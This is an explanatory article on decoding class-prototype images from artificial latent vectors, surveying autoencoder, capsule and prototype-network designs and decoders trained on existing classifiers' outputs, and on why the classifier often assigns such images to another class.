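# Class-prototype images decoded from artificial latent vectors, and why classifiers often assign them to another class

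## What a class-prototype image is and how one is decoded

A class-prototype image is a synthetic picture meant to show what an image classifier treats as a typical member of one of its classes. A classifier that sorts handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9 would have ten, one for each digit. One way to make them uses a second network, a decoder, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. A researcher writes down the list that should stand for "5" and runs the decoder on it. The classifier often labels the resulting image as a digit other than 5.

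### Classifiers, codes and decoders

A classifier takes an image and gives a score to each class it knows. The usual teaching example is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so that each image amounts to 784 brightness values. A digit classifier turns those 784 values into ten raw scores, the logits, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function converts the logits v_0 to v_9 into probabilities:

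p_k = exp(v_k) / (exp(v_0) + exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_9))

Suppose the classifier gives the digit 7 a logit of 6, the digit 1 a logit of 3 and the other eight digits a logit of 0. Softmax then assigns about 93.5% to the 7, about 4.7% to the 1 and about 0.2% to each of the rest. The class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, and the classifier outputs that class.

A code, or latent vector, is a short list of numbers that a network uses to represent an image. The network, or part of a network, that produces the code is the encoder. An autoencoder joins an encoder to a decoder and trains the pair to reproduce the input image. *gradient routing masking gradients to localize computation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a small example in which the encoder reduces each digit image to 32 numbers and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning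 through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) puts an autoencoder inside a digit classifier. Its codes have 40 numbers, and training penalises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to decode only the codes that real images produce, so a code written by hand may not decode to a sensible image. The variational autoencoder (VAE) partly fixes this. Its encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and training draws the value at random from that distribution, so the decoder learns to decode noisy codes. Training also includes a penalty that pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. As a result, the codes of real images gather around the origin with fewer gaps between them, and neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar images.

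None of this reserves a place in the code for a class. In a 40-number code, the information that marks an image as a 5 may be spread across all 40 numbers. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018) note in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* that designers can add terms to the training objective that give certain positions in the code a specific meaning. A class coordinate is a position, or block of positions, that stands for one class.

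The other way to get class coordinates is to use the classifier itself as the encoder, since its output already has one entry per class. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) describes this as an autoencoder in which the classifier encodes, the prediction vector is the code and a separately trained network decodes. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) uses the logits as the code. Its decoder also receives 120 random numbers, so one set of logits can yield many images.

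### The procedure in four steps

Let f be the target classifier, the one that the prototype should describe, and let g be the decoder. The basic procedure is short.

1. Choose the class coordinate. For the digit 5 in a ten-coordinate code that starts at 0, this is the sixth entry.
2. Write an artificial code z, for instance a one-hot vector, with 1 in the chosen entry and 0 in the other nine.
3. Decode it: x = g(z). The image x is the decoded prototype.
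4. Pass the image back through the target classifier and read off the class with the highest score in f(x) = f(g(z)).

A web post, *creating interpretable latent spaces with gradient routing*, offers the first three steps as a browser demo. Its author trained a VAE on MNIST with ten coordinates, one for each digit, and gave each coordinate a slider that changes the decoded digit. In some training runs the model represented 5 in the negative direction, so the code for a 5 had −1 in the sixth entry and 0 elsewhere. This matters for the second step, because writing +1 in that entry would have given the wrong code. The author dealt with this by replacing negative values in the code with zero, which left only the positive direction.

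Steps three and four together make a round trip. The minimum requirement for success is that the largest entry of f(g(z)) belongs to the intended class, the one whose coordinate the researcher set. The round-trip agreement is the share of round trips that succeed over many codes. This measure is coarse because a picture that scores 41% for "5" and 40% for "3" counts the same as one that scores 99.9% for "5".

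A stricter standard is that the score must match as well as the class. *DiffEx* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers of microscope images, adds a term to the training of its image generator so that a generated image keeps the original's classification score. An artificial code has no original image, but if the code z is itself a vector of logits, f(g(z)) can be compared with z instead and should be close to it in all ten entries. The entries of a separate VAE's code are not classifier scores, so only the class can be compared.

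### Five things called a prototype

Li and colleagues note that "prototype" has several meanings. Five of them come up in work on image classifiers, and they are used to answer different questions.

The simplest class prototype is the average of a class's images. For the digit 5, this means adding up every training image of a 5, pixel by pixel, and dividing by the number of images. The result shows what the images have in common at each pixel, and it is blurred wherever handwriting varies. Computing it doesn't require a classifier. *Tree Space Prototypes* (2016), a study of prototypes for ensembles of decision trees, instead takes its prototypes from the training set, on the grounds that combining examples this way isn't meaningful for data such as images and text.

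The most central real image is the actual example that best represents the class. The k-medoids method, for example, picks real examples with the smallest total distance to the others. Bien and Tibshirani (2012), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, select several examples per class so that the neighbourhoods around them contain many images of their own class and few of any other. They demonstrate this on a postal dataset with 7,291 training images of handwritten digits. If the distance compares pixels, the chosen image reflects the data. Karolczak (2025) measures distance between a model's internal representations, so the choice also depends on the model.

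A learned prototype vector is a point in the space of codes that the network compares new images with, and it need not look like anything. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) trains an encoder, averages the codes of a few labelled examples per class, and classifies a new image by its distance to each average. The network of Li and colleagues learns its reference points directly. It uses 15 vectors for ten digits, and the decoder can turn them into pictures. To get realistic pictures, they had to add a training term that keeps every vector close to the code of some real image. When they removed that term in a second experiment, on rendered images of cars, the decoded vectors stopped looking like real cars. The problem persists in later work that compares parts of images with learned prototypes. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of that work, gives the quality and quantity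 of prototypes as the main open concern.

From here on, "decoded prototype" means the image that a decoder produces from an artificial code. It shows only what that decoder outputs for that code. The network at least uses a learned prototype vector in its own classifications, whereas a handwritten code may be one that no real image has ever produced.

An optimised prototype is made by searching for the image that the classifier scores most highly for a class. According to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), the first such search on a deep convolutional classifier maximised the logit, which is the class score before softmax.

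People often run two of these questions together. *A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research for water resources scientists* (2017), for example, defines a prototype as the input that is "most typical" or "most preferred" for a class. The preferred input maximises p(class | x), the probability of the class given the image. The typical input maximises p(x | class), the probability of the image given the class. Bayes' rule connects them:

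log p(x | class) = log p(class | x) + log p(x) − log p(class)

The last term is the same for every image. The classifier must therefore score a typical 5 as a 5, and the image must also be plausible. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses this identity to justify adding a model of p(x) to the search for an optimised prototype. The identity also shows the limit of the fourth step above, which checks the classifier's score but not the image's plausibility.

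Montavon and colleagues point out that a class may have several separate peaks of probability, in which case no single prototype represents it fully. For example, three of the 15 vectors that Li and colleagues trained decode to the digit 6, and the three images differ in the angle of the stroke and in where the loop closes.

### Four possible outcomes

Both the target classifier and a person should judge a decoded prototype, because the classifier's score may not match what the image looks like. The person should name the digit without knowing which one the researcher intended, because it is easy to see a 5 in a smudge after being told it is a 5.

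| | A person recognises the intended class | A person does not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier returns the intended class** | A candidate prototype, readable and consistent with the classifier | The image holds something the classifier responds to, in a form people cannot read |
| **Classifier returns another class** | The image looks right but lacks, or adds, something that matters to the classifier | The code or the decoder has probably failed |

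An experiment by Montavon and colleagues gives examples of both cells in the top row. They used three methods to search for optimised prototypes of the ten digits in a three-layer network. The network classified every image with full certainty, but the images were sharp and realistic only when the search included a model of the data or a decoder. The network's certainty therefore could not distinguish the readable images from the unreadable ones.

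The lower left cell is the puzzling one, because a person looking at the picture would see nothing wrong. Blandfort and colleagues review research on adversarial noise that helps explain it, showing that convolutional networks respond to image features that people do not. A decoder can produce the strokes of a 5 and still get those features wrong.

In the digit network of Li and colleagues, one of the 15 vectors decodes to what looks like a 2 but is more strongly tied to 7 and 8. A large negative weight between a vector and a digit in this network means that distance from the vector counts against that digit. This vector's weights are −2.69 for 2, −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. Li and colleagues treat it as a prototype shared by the three digits, and observe that the picture would resemble a 7 without its tail and an 8 with two of its endpoints joined. The digit a person sees can therefore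 be a poor guide to how the network uses the vector, although the weights apply to distances between codes and do not settle how the network would label the decoded picture.

### Why people make such images

One reason is to debug the classifier. A classifier can score well on test images by exploiting an accidental pattern in the dataset, so Montavon and colleagues argue that even when accuracy is high, it is necessary to check what the model has learned, especially in medicine and self-driving cars. If the prototype for a disease showed a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, the developers would know to check whether the classifier relies on that label. This works only if the image reflects the classifier's own criteria, because a decoder that drew a label-free scan regardless of what the classifier relies on would hide the fault.

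Prototype images are also used to help people understand classifiers. Montavon and colleagues distinguish interpreting a class, which means putting an abstract concept into a form people can understand, from explaining a single decision, for example with a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to it. A prototype image is a form of interpretation. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2019) similarly describes synthetic prototypes as pictures of what a network recognizes as a member of a class. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to text. It adjusts an image generator's prompt until the generated images strongly activate the classifier for a chosen class, then uses those images to write a report on the patterns and biases associated with that class. It needs neither the training data nor the true labels, so it is useful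 to an outsider who has only the model.

People also want to find out what a model has kept from its training data. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) trains a decoder on a classifier's internal codes and compares its reconstructions with those of an ordinary autoencoder to see what the classifier has discarded. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) recovers individual training images from a small classifier on top of a large pre-trained network. It reconstructs the internal vectors the small classifier was trained on, then maps them back into images. Each recovered image is evidence about one training example, which may be quite unlike the rest of its class. It can also breach the privacy of the person in the photograph, so *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* treats the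 decoder as a tool for an attacker who has never seen the training data.

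## Training a model that has a coordinate for each class

To write a code for a class by hand, a researcher has to know which numbers in the code represent the class, and the decoder has to have been trained on similar codes. Training the encoder and decoder together on labelled images can meet both requirements. In the designs below, the model also classifies images from their codes, so it is its own target classifier. The designs differ in how strongly they link a vector to a class and in how close that vector is to the codes of real images.

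### One number per digit

The simplest design is the ten-slider digit model behind the browser demo described earlier. Its author trained it with the ordinary VAE objective, which has no term for the class. The labels come in through gradient routing, a method of controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. A network learns by measuring its error and passing a correction, the gradient, backwards through its calculations. Detaching a number leaves its value in place but stops the correction from passing back through it. For a picture of a 5, training runs like this:

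1. The encoder turns the picture into ten numbers.
2. The training code detaches every number except the sixth, which stands for 5.
3. The decoder receives all ten numbers and redraws the picture.
4. The error corrects the whole decoder, but it reaches the encoder only through the sixth number.

Pictures of 5s therefore train the encoder only on what to put in the sixth entry, which comes to specialise in 5s. The model needed no further regularisation, although gradient routing had sometimes required it in other experiments.

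Taking the largest of the ten entries as the predicted digit gave an accuracy of 92.58%. The author found this remarkable because no term in the loss requires the labelled entry to be the largest. The errors also matter to someone who wants prototypes, since about 7% of images had their largest entry for the wrong digit. This accuracy is for the encoder on real images, and the author gave no figure for decoding a one-hot code into an image and encoding that image again.

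The training objective also doesn't favor positive values over negative ones. If the encoder gives −1 for every 5 and the decoder learns to draw a 5 from −1, the reconstruction is as good as it would be with +1, and the VAE's penalty is the same. This is why 5 pointed in the negative direction in some runs. A ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, fixes this, but the author called it impractical and used it only to make the demo look tidy. The author also needed several training attempts to get a model that behaved well enough to show. It helps anyone repeating the recipe to encode some real 5s and see where they land before writing a code for 5.

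The reconstructions were mediocre. The author suspected that this was due to the very simple layers, the limit of ten numbers and the lack of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and wondered whether one number per digit is an unnatural way to represent handwriting. A single number can hardly record the slant, width and curvature of a 5. Any further detail has to reach the decoder through the other nine entries, which the encoder was never trained to fill for pictures of 5s. The code for a real 5 may therefore have non-zero values in entries where the one-hot code has zeros.

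A reader of the post objected that the result was nearly a tautology, because the author had needed the labels to decide where to detach and so had put the structure into the code. The reader compared the method to training ten autoencoders, one per digit, and stitching them together. The author replied that the loss was unchanged and that success was not certain in advance. The encoder presumably also shares computation between digits before it specialises, and ten separate autoencoders would give no code to classify from, only ten reconstruction errors to compare. The reader then withdrew the comparison, and the author agreed that the application had no practical use.

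This is a good objection to any claim that the model discovered the digit classes. It matters less for prototypes, because the designer wants to give each coordinate a meaning and only needs to know whether that worked. The 92.58% figure suggests that it mostly worked.

### A block of numbers per class

Capsule networks give each class a block of numbers, which leaves room for variation within the class. A capsule is a group of neurons whose values describe properties of an object, such as the width and position of a pen stroke. CapsNet, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017, ends in one capsule of 16 numbers for each digit. The capsule's length as a vector, scaled to between 0 and 1, is the score for that digit, and training makes the true digit's capsule long.

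CapsNet also has a decoder. During training, the network sets every capsule to zero except the one for the true digit, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that capsule. This masking helps in making prototypes because an artificial code with one filled capsule and nine zeroed ones has the same format as the training codes.

It is still unclear which 16 values to write in the filled block, because CapsNet's training rewards a long capsule and leaves its direction open. If capsules had two numbers instead of 16, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) would score equally well, since all have length 1. A researcher who picks one may choose a direction that no real 5 uses. Averaging capsules doesn't reliably help either, since the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of only 0.71. Deliège, Cioppa and Van Droogenbroeck (2018), in *HitNet*, point out that the designer cannot control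 which part of the sphere the capsules of a class will occupy, and that two images of one class may have capsules far apart. To explore what a capsule encodes, CapsNet's users therefore have to start from the capsule of a real image and alter it.

HitNet reverses the arrangement. It gives each class a block of 16 numbers, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a block is a point in a 16-dimensional cube. Training pulls the block of the true class towards the centre of the cube, (0.5, …, 0.5), and pushes the other blocks away from it. The network outputs the class whose block is nearest to the centre.

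The loss depends on how far each class's block is from the centre of the cube. For the true class, it is zero within a distance of 0.1, which Deliège and colleagues call the hit zone. It then rises with a slope of 0.2 up to a distance of 0.2, a slope of 0.4 up to 0.3, and so on. A true-class block at distance 0.25 therefore has a loss of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. For every other class, the loss is zero at a distance of 0.9 or more and grows in the same stepwise way as the block gets closer, at half the weight. The greatest possible distance is 2, at the corners of the cube. The full objective adds 0.392 times the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

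To obtain a prototype, Deliège and colleagues put 0.5 in all 16 positions of the chosen block, set the other blocks to zero and run the decoder. The designer knows this vector before training begins. It also lies close to codes that the decoder was trained on, at least for images whose blocks reached the hit zone. Since the loss is zero throughout that zone, training does not push the codes to its exact centre, and perhaps no real image has ever produced this exact vector. But Deliège and colleagues estimate that the individual values for real images mostly fall between 0.45 and 0.55. Changing a value within that range alters the digit's position, the thickness of its strokes or some local feature.

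The design didn't reduce accuracy on MNIST, where HitNet's average test error was 0.38%, against 0.52% for a conventional network of similar structure and 0.79% for a CapsNet-like one. The prototypes were much worse on harder datasets. They lacked detail on Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) and were little more than blurred backgrounds on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Deliège and colleagues blame the shallow decoder, the short capsules and the need to reconstruct the background along with the object.

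The HitNet paper describes the decoded image as the network's reference image for the class. The direct test would be to feed the image back to HitNet and see which block lands nearest to the centre. The paper doesn't report this test for any of its datasets.

In the closest experiment, Deliège and colleagues altered the class block of a real image, decoded it, and added back the fine detail that the decoder had lost. Networks trained with these composites as extra data had an average MNIST error of 0.33%, compared with 0.38% without them, so the altered images evidently kept useful information about their class. But each composite included detail from a real image, which a decoded prototype lacks.

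Separate blocks do not make the classes mutually exclusive. In another experiment, Deliège and colleagues switched off the loss for whichever wrong class came closest to the centre, to find mislabelled images. Over 20 trained models, 71 MNIST training images had a second class inside the hit zone on average, and 33 of these paired a 4 with a 9. A code constructed by hand for 4 has zeros in the block for 9, but the picture decoded from it could still resemble both digits.

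### Learned prototype vectors

HitNet uses a reference point chosen by its designers. Other models learn their reference points along with the rest of the network, so identifying which class a learned vector belongs to takes some care.

The digit network of Li and colleagues has 15 such vectors, p_1 to p_15, in a code of 40 numbers. It encodes an image as z, computes the squared distance d_j from z to each p_j, and forms a score for each digit k from learned weights W:

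v_k = W_k1 d_1 + W_k2 d_2 + … + W_k15 d_15

The training objective combines classification error, reconstruction error and two terms for the vectors. The first term, described earlier, draws each vector towards the code of some real image. The second draws each image's code towards some vector, so that the vectors spread out over the data. When Li and colleagues dropped the second term in their experiment on cars, some vectors decoded to similar pictures and the set no longer covered the range of images. On digits, the full network reached 99.22% test accuracy, nearly the same as the 99.23% of an ordinary convolutional network.

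For 14 of the 15 vectors, the digit with the most negative weight is also the digit that the decoded picture resembles. The exception looks like a 2 but has more negative weights for 7 and 8. If an image's code falls exactly on this vector, its distance to the vector is zero, so all ten of the vector's weights drop out of the sum. The result then depends on the distances to the other 14 vectors. Two of those also look like a 2 and have weights of −8.78 and −13.31 for that digit, while the only vector that looks like a 7 has a weight of −22.36 for 7. If the exception lies near the other 2s and far from the 7, then 7 will probably score far lower than 2. The table of weights doesn't contain these distances, so it doesn't show whether the network would classify the picture as a 7.

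A more direct method is to classify each prototype with the model itself. In *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) trained networks of this type on Fashion-MNIST and coloured each prototype by the class the model assigned it. They used the colours to make the explanations easier to read and did not count how often the assigned class matched the picture's appearance.

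#### Fixing the link in advance

Li and colleagues mention a special case that removes the ambiguity. The designer uses one vector per class and fixes the weights so that each class's score is minus the distance to its own vector. The network then assigns each code to the class with the nearest vector. Provided that no two vectors coincide, a code equal to p_5, the vector for class 5, scores 0 for class 5 and below 0 for every other class. The network must therefore assign it to class 5. This is the clearest guarantee about a code among the designs in this section, and it holds however badly the training went.

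Vadillo and colleagues build their model on this rule, but to allow for variety they give each class a Gaussian distribution of prototypes instead of a single vector. The model draws one prototype per class and classifies the image by the nearest, then repeats this with new draws and averages the results. An extra term in the training objective fits each distribution to the codes of its class, so that a drawn prototype is likely to resemble a real code. The model reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. The type of autoencoder affected the decoded pictures more than the accuracy. A plain autoencoder's prototypes were about as good as a VAE's when codes had ten numbers, but clearly worse when they had 40.

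Learning vector quantisation, an older family of methods, also classifies by the nearest labelled prototype. In *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl train an autoencoder on MNIST, use learning vector quantisation to learn prototypes and a suitable distance measure in its code space, and then decode the prototypes into images. When each class was a single digit, the decoded prototypes looked like plausible digits.

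They then grouped the digits, with 0 and 1 in one class and 2 and 3 in the other. With one prototype per class, the decoded image resembled two digits laid on top of each other. When each class had two prototypes, these separated into the individual digits, although training supplied only the group labels. Accuracy hardly changed, at 91.5% with one prototype per class and 92.9% with two. When the classes were 1 and 7 against 3 and 8, accuracy was 94.0% with one and 93.9% with two. A vector can thus represent its class well enough for classification while lying between two clusters of codes from real images, where the decoder produces an image of neither digit. Veen and colleagues leave open how distances between codes relate to distances between the decoded images.

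#### Prototypes with labels that the classifier does not use

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) designed ProtoVAE so that its decisions could be explained. The model gives each class several prototypes, five per digit for MNIST, and uses their labels in two terms of the training objective. For a picture of a 5, the VAE loss pulls the code towards the prototypes labelled 5, most strongly towards those it already resembles. The other term keeps prototypes of the same class from collapsing into one. The final classifier receives the image's similarity to every prototype, but not the prototypes' labels, and learns its own weights, so nothing forces it to count similarity to a "5" prototype as evidence for a 5.

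With the full objective, Gautam and colleagues' model reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. When they removed the term that pulls the data towards the prototypes, accuracy fell to 58.8% and the decoded prototypes became unreliable. When they also removed the term that spreads the prototypes apart, accuracy was back at 98.9%. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from spreading the prototypes apart without keeping the data near them.

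A prototype can be labelled as one class but lie among the codes of another. Gautam and colleagues found an example when they trained ProtoVAE to tell men from women in CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrities. The model had 20 prototypes for each class and reached 98.2% accuracy, but one decoded "male" prototype looked out of place, and its vector lay among the codes of women. They suggest that it may help the model to represent men with long hair, whom no other male prototype covers. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Anyone who decoded this vector as the model's picture of a man would be relying on its label, even though the codes around it are those of women.

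Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, argue that ProtoVAE's prototypes often lie far from the data. They trained ProtoVAE and their own model to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, using 20 prototypes and unequal numbers of each digit. Most of ProtoVAE's prototypes decoded to abstract shapes, and nearly all of the images were closest to the same few prototypes. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that the classification loss pushes the prototypes to the outer edges of the code space, away from the opposite class. They designed the test to show their own model's strengths and ran ProtoVAE with its default settings, so the test may exaggerate the difference between the models. It still shows that a class label alone will not keep a prototype near the codes of real images.

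Their alternative, ProtoGMVAE, uses prototypes without class labels. It models the codes as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, called components, and the centre of each component is a prototype. The encoder gives the probability that an image belongs to each component, and a linear layer turns these probabilities into class scores. To draw prototype 7, one gives the model a one-hot vector with 1 in the seventh place. The model converts this vector into the centre of the seventh component, which the decoder turns into an image.

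This code is fully artificial, but the model was trained with it. The training loss goes through the components one at a time and enters exactly these one-hot vectors, so the decoder is trained on codes around each centre. The seventh coordinate, however, stands for a component, not a class. After training, Blanchard and colleagues read the class from the weights of the linear layer. The layer has no constant term, so a one-hot vector picks out a single set of weights, and the largest weight gives the class the layer would output. A component may also represent several similar classes, such as pullovers, coats and shirts.

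ProtoGMVAE was slightly less accurate than ProtoVAE, with 99.1% against 99.4% on MNIST and 82.0% against 84.6% on CIFAR-10. Its decoded prototypes were closer to real images. The average squared pixel difference between an MNIST image and the prototype the model matched to it was 0.0041, compared with 0.0086 for ProtoVAE. This measures how well the prototypes cover the data, but it doesn't show whether the encoder would assign a decoded prototype to the component that produced it.

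### What each design guarantees about the vector

A handwritten or learned code needs a known class and a position near the codes of real images, and the table compares the designs on both.

| Design | Vector to decode | What ties it to a class | What keeps it near real codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-routed VAE | One-hot, after checking the sign | Each entry of the encoder learns from one digit | Only the general VAE penalty |
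| CapsNet | No fixed vector | The length of the class's block | Starting from a real image |
| HitNet | 0.5 throughout one block, zeros elsewhere | The loss pulls the true class to this point | The same loss, together with masking |
| Li and colleagues, learned weights | Learned vector | Weights, which may link it to several classes | A term that draws it to a real code |
| Vadillo and colleagues | Vector drawn from the class's distribution | The nearest-prototype rule, fixed in advance | A term that fits the distribution to the class |
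| Veen and colleagues | Learned vector | A label and the nearest-prototype rule | Nothing if the class has several clusters |
| ProtoVAE | Learned vector | A label that the final classifier does not receive | A pull on the codes of its class, which can fail |
| ProtoGMVAE | Centre of a component, from a one-hot vector | Weights, read after training | Training on the same one-hot vectors |

Even the strongest of these ties applies only to the vector before it is decoded. Reconstruction training encodes a real image x as e(x) and teaches the decoder g to make g(e(x)) look like x. None of the objectives above has a term requiring that a code z, once decoded and re-encoded as e(g(z)), stay in the same class. For example, the nearest-prototype rule always assigns p_5 to class 5, but the image decoded from p_5 may have a code nearer to p_3.

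All of these designs also require training the whole model together, or at least fitting the classifier to the autoencoder's codes. They therefore cannot be used to inspect an existing classifier that was trained without a decoder.

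## Adding a decoder to an existing classifier

To inspect an existing classifier f, a researcher can leave it unchanged and train only a decoder, using the output of f as the code. The procedure has three steps.

1. Run f on a large set of images, x_1 to x_N, and save the output f(x_i) for each image.
2. Train a network g to turn each output back into its image. The simplest objective is to minimise the total squared pixel error, ||g(f(x_1)) − x_1||² + … + ||g(f(x_N)) − x_N||².
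3. Run g on the code of interest, which can be one written by hand.

The images don't need labels, and the researcher needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. The main difficulty is that many different images can produce the same output, so there is usually no single correct image to return. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) mentions this as a complication for learned inverses and searches for each image by optimisation instead.

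### What the last layer of AlexNet retains

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained a separate decoder for each layer, using squared error. The last layer, FC8, holds the 1,000 logits. Its decoder passes them through three layers of 4,096 units, arranges the result as a 4 by 4 grid and doubles its width and height five times to produce a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Decoding one image took about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the optimisation method.

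The images decoded from the logits were blurry, but they had the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right places. A classifier has no obvious need to keep colour or position in its class scores. To find out where this information was, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue versions of it, and decoded the logits of each complete, with only the five largest values kept, and with the five largest set to zero. The quality of the reconstruction depended little on the top five classes, which showed that most of the information was in the small scores of the other 995.

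This is a problem for handwritten codes, because a one-hot vector removes exactly those small scores. Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried such codes, setting one FC8 value and leaving the rest at zero. The images looked more like averages of all the pictures in a class than like the stereotypical object they had expected, such as a stereotypical apple from the code for "apple". Only some of the images were interpretable.

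The decoder also adds information that is not in the code. Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded a hand-designed description of the edges in greyscale images, which contains no colour information. The decoder still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees, often correctly, because it had learned what they usually look like. Decoding random codes for AlexNet's fully connected layers also produced somewhat realistic images. A realistic decoded image is therefore weak evidence that a real image could have produced the code.

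### Pixel, feature and adversarial losses

Squared pixel error can be lower for a worse reconstruction. Suppose the original image has black and white stripes, with black as 0 and white as 1. If the decoder draws the stripes perfectly but shifts them by one stripe, every pixel is wrong by 1. If it draws plain grey, every pixel is wrong by only 0.5, so the squared error is a quarter as large. A decoder that can't place details accurately can therefore reduce its error by blurring them.

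Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, replaced this objective with a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img

The feature loss, L_feat, is the squared difference between a trained network's internal features for the original image and for the decoded one. These features change little when a detail moves slightly, but they respond to sharp edges and textures. The adversarial loss, L_adv, uses another network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the decoder to tell decoded images from real ones. The decoder's loss falls as the discriminator gives decoded images a higher probability of being real. The last term, L_img, is the squared pixel error.

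Dosovitskiy and Brox removed loss terms to see what each contributed. With only the pixel loss, the images were too smooth. Pixel and adversarial losses together gave sharp images of objects that were not in the original, since any natural-looking picture that roughly matches the blurry image satisfies both terms. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy, because many unnatural images have the same features as a natural one. Removing the pixel loss harmed the images least, but it made training less stable and caused artefacts at the borders.

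They also distinguished an inverse that recovers the image, so that g(f(x)) ≈ x, from one that recovers the code, so that f(g(z)) ≈ z. Squared-error training aims at the first, but a decoded prototype needs the second. The table gives both errors for FC6, the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, with 100% set to the average distance between two unrelated test images.

| Method | Error in pixels | Error in features |
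|---|---|---|
| Optimising an image for each code | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel loss alone | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder trained on all three losses | 55% | 48% |

The decoder with the lowest pixel error had the highest feature error. Its images resembled the originals, but AlexNet's features for them were almost as far from the original features as an unrelated photograph's features were. Adding the other two losses reduced the feature error considerably. When decoding from FC8, the decoder trained with all three losses had a pixel error of 63% and a feature error of 29%.

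Dosovitskiy and Brox found the same difference when they repeatedly decoded an image's features and passed the result back through AlexNet to get new features, up to 20 times. With all three losses, the images changed little over several rounds, while with the pixel loss alone they quickly drifted away from the original. This is encouraging for prototypes, but every sequence started from a real photograph, and the feature loss used AlexNet itself, so the decoder was trained to agree with the classifier under study.

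That second point doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Dosovitskiy and Brox computed the feature loss with a network trained on videos instead, the feature error for FC6 was 57%, well below 79%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) later found that distances between deep features match human judgements of similarity much better than pixel measures do, across several architectures and kinds of training. A feature loss from almost any good network should therefore improve appearance, but if the aim is agreement with a particular classifier, that classifier's features are the better choice.

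### One-hot codes for 530 faces

In *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Yang, Chang and Liang trained a decoder specifically to accept one-hot codes. They trained their target classifier on FaceScrub to identify the person in a photograph. They obtained 48,579 photographs of 530 people from the dataset and reduced them to greyscale faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier reached 85.7% accuracy on test images.

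In their scenario, an attacker can run the classifier but has none of its training photographs. They therefore trained the decoder on CelebA, after removing 296 celebrities who also appear in FaceScrub. This left 195,727 photographs of 9,881 people, none of whom the classifier was trained to recognize. The classifier still outputs 530 probabilities for each photograph, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the face from them.

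The replacement images have to be similar in kind to the originals. A decoder trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, reconstructed faces poorly. But when Yang and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on five digits and its decoder on the other five, the decoder could still produce digits missing from its training set.

#### Truncation

The attacker may also have only part of the classifier's output, since many services report just the top few classes. Yang and colleagues handle this by truncating the output, which means keeping the m largest probabilities and setting the rest to zero. With m = 2, for example:

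(0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0)

The remaining values stay the same, so they no longer add up to 1. The decoder g trains on the truncated vectors to minimise the squared difference between g(trunc_m(f(a))) and a, where a is a CelebA face.

To get one image per person, Yang and colleagues set m = 1, so each training code had a single non-zero entry. After training, they gave the decoder 530 one-hot vectors, one for each identity in FaceScrub. It produced recognisable faces with distinct eyes, noses and beards. A decoder trained on full vectors did not produce recognisable faces from the same inputs, and neither did an earlier attack that optimised an image for each class.

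Yang and colleagues think the decoder trained on full vectors had probably overfitted, so that a slight change to its input could alter the image dramatically. The AlexNet experiments suggest that it had come to depend on the small scores, since training will teach a decoder to use them if they contain most of the information about an image. A one-hot vector sets 529 of the 530 entries to zero, a pattern that never occurred in training. Truncation removes the small scores during training as well, so the decoder has to rely on the one entry that remains.

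Even so, the one-hot vectors did not match the training codes exactly. Truncation preserves the classifier's confidence, so a training code might have 0.6 in the entry where the one-hot vector has 1. Confidence was probably lower for people outside FaceScrub than for those in it, so few training codes would have had an entry close to 1. The decoder evidently worked despite this difference.

The squared-error objective favours averages, which suggests that the best output for person 12 is roughly an average of the CelebA faces that the classifier assigned to person 12. None of those faces shows person 12, but their average can still resemble that person if the classifier picks out strangers with similar features. The average would also include whatever else those strangers have in common.

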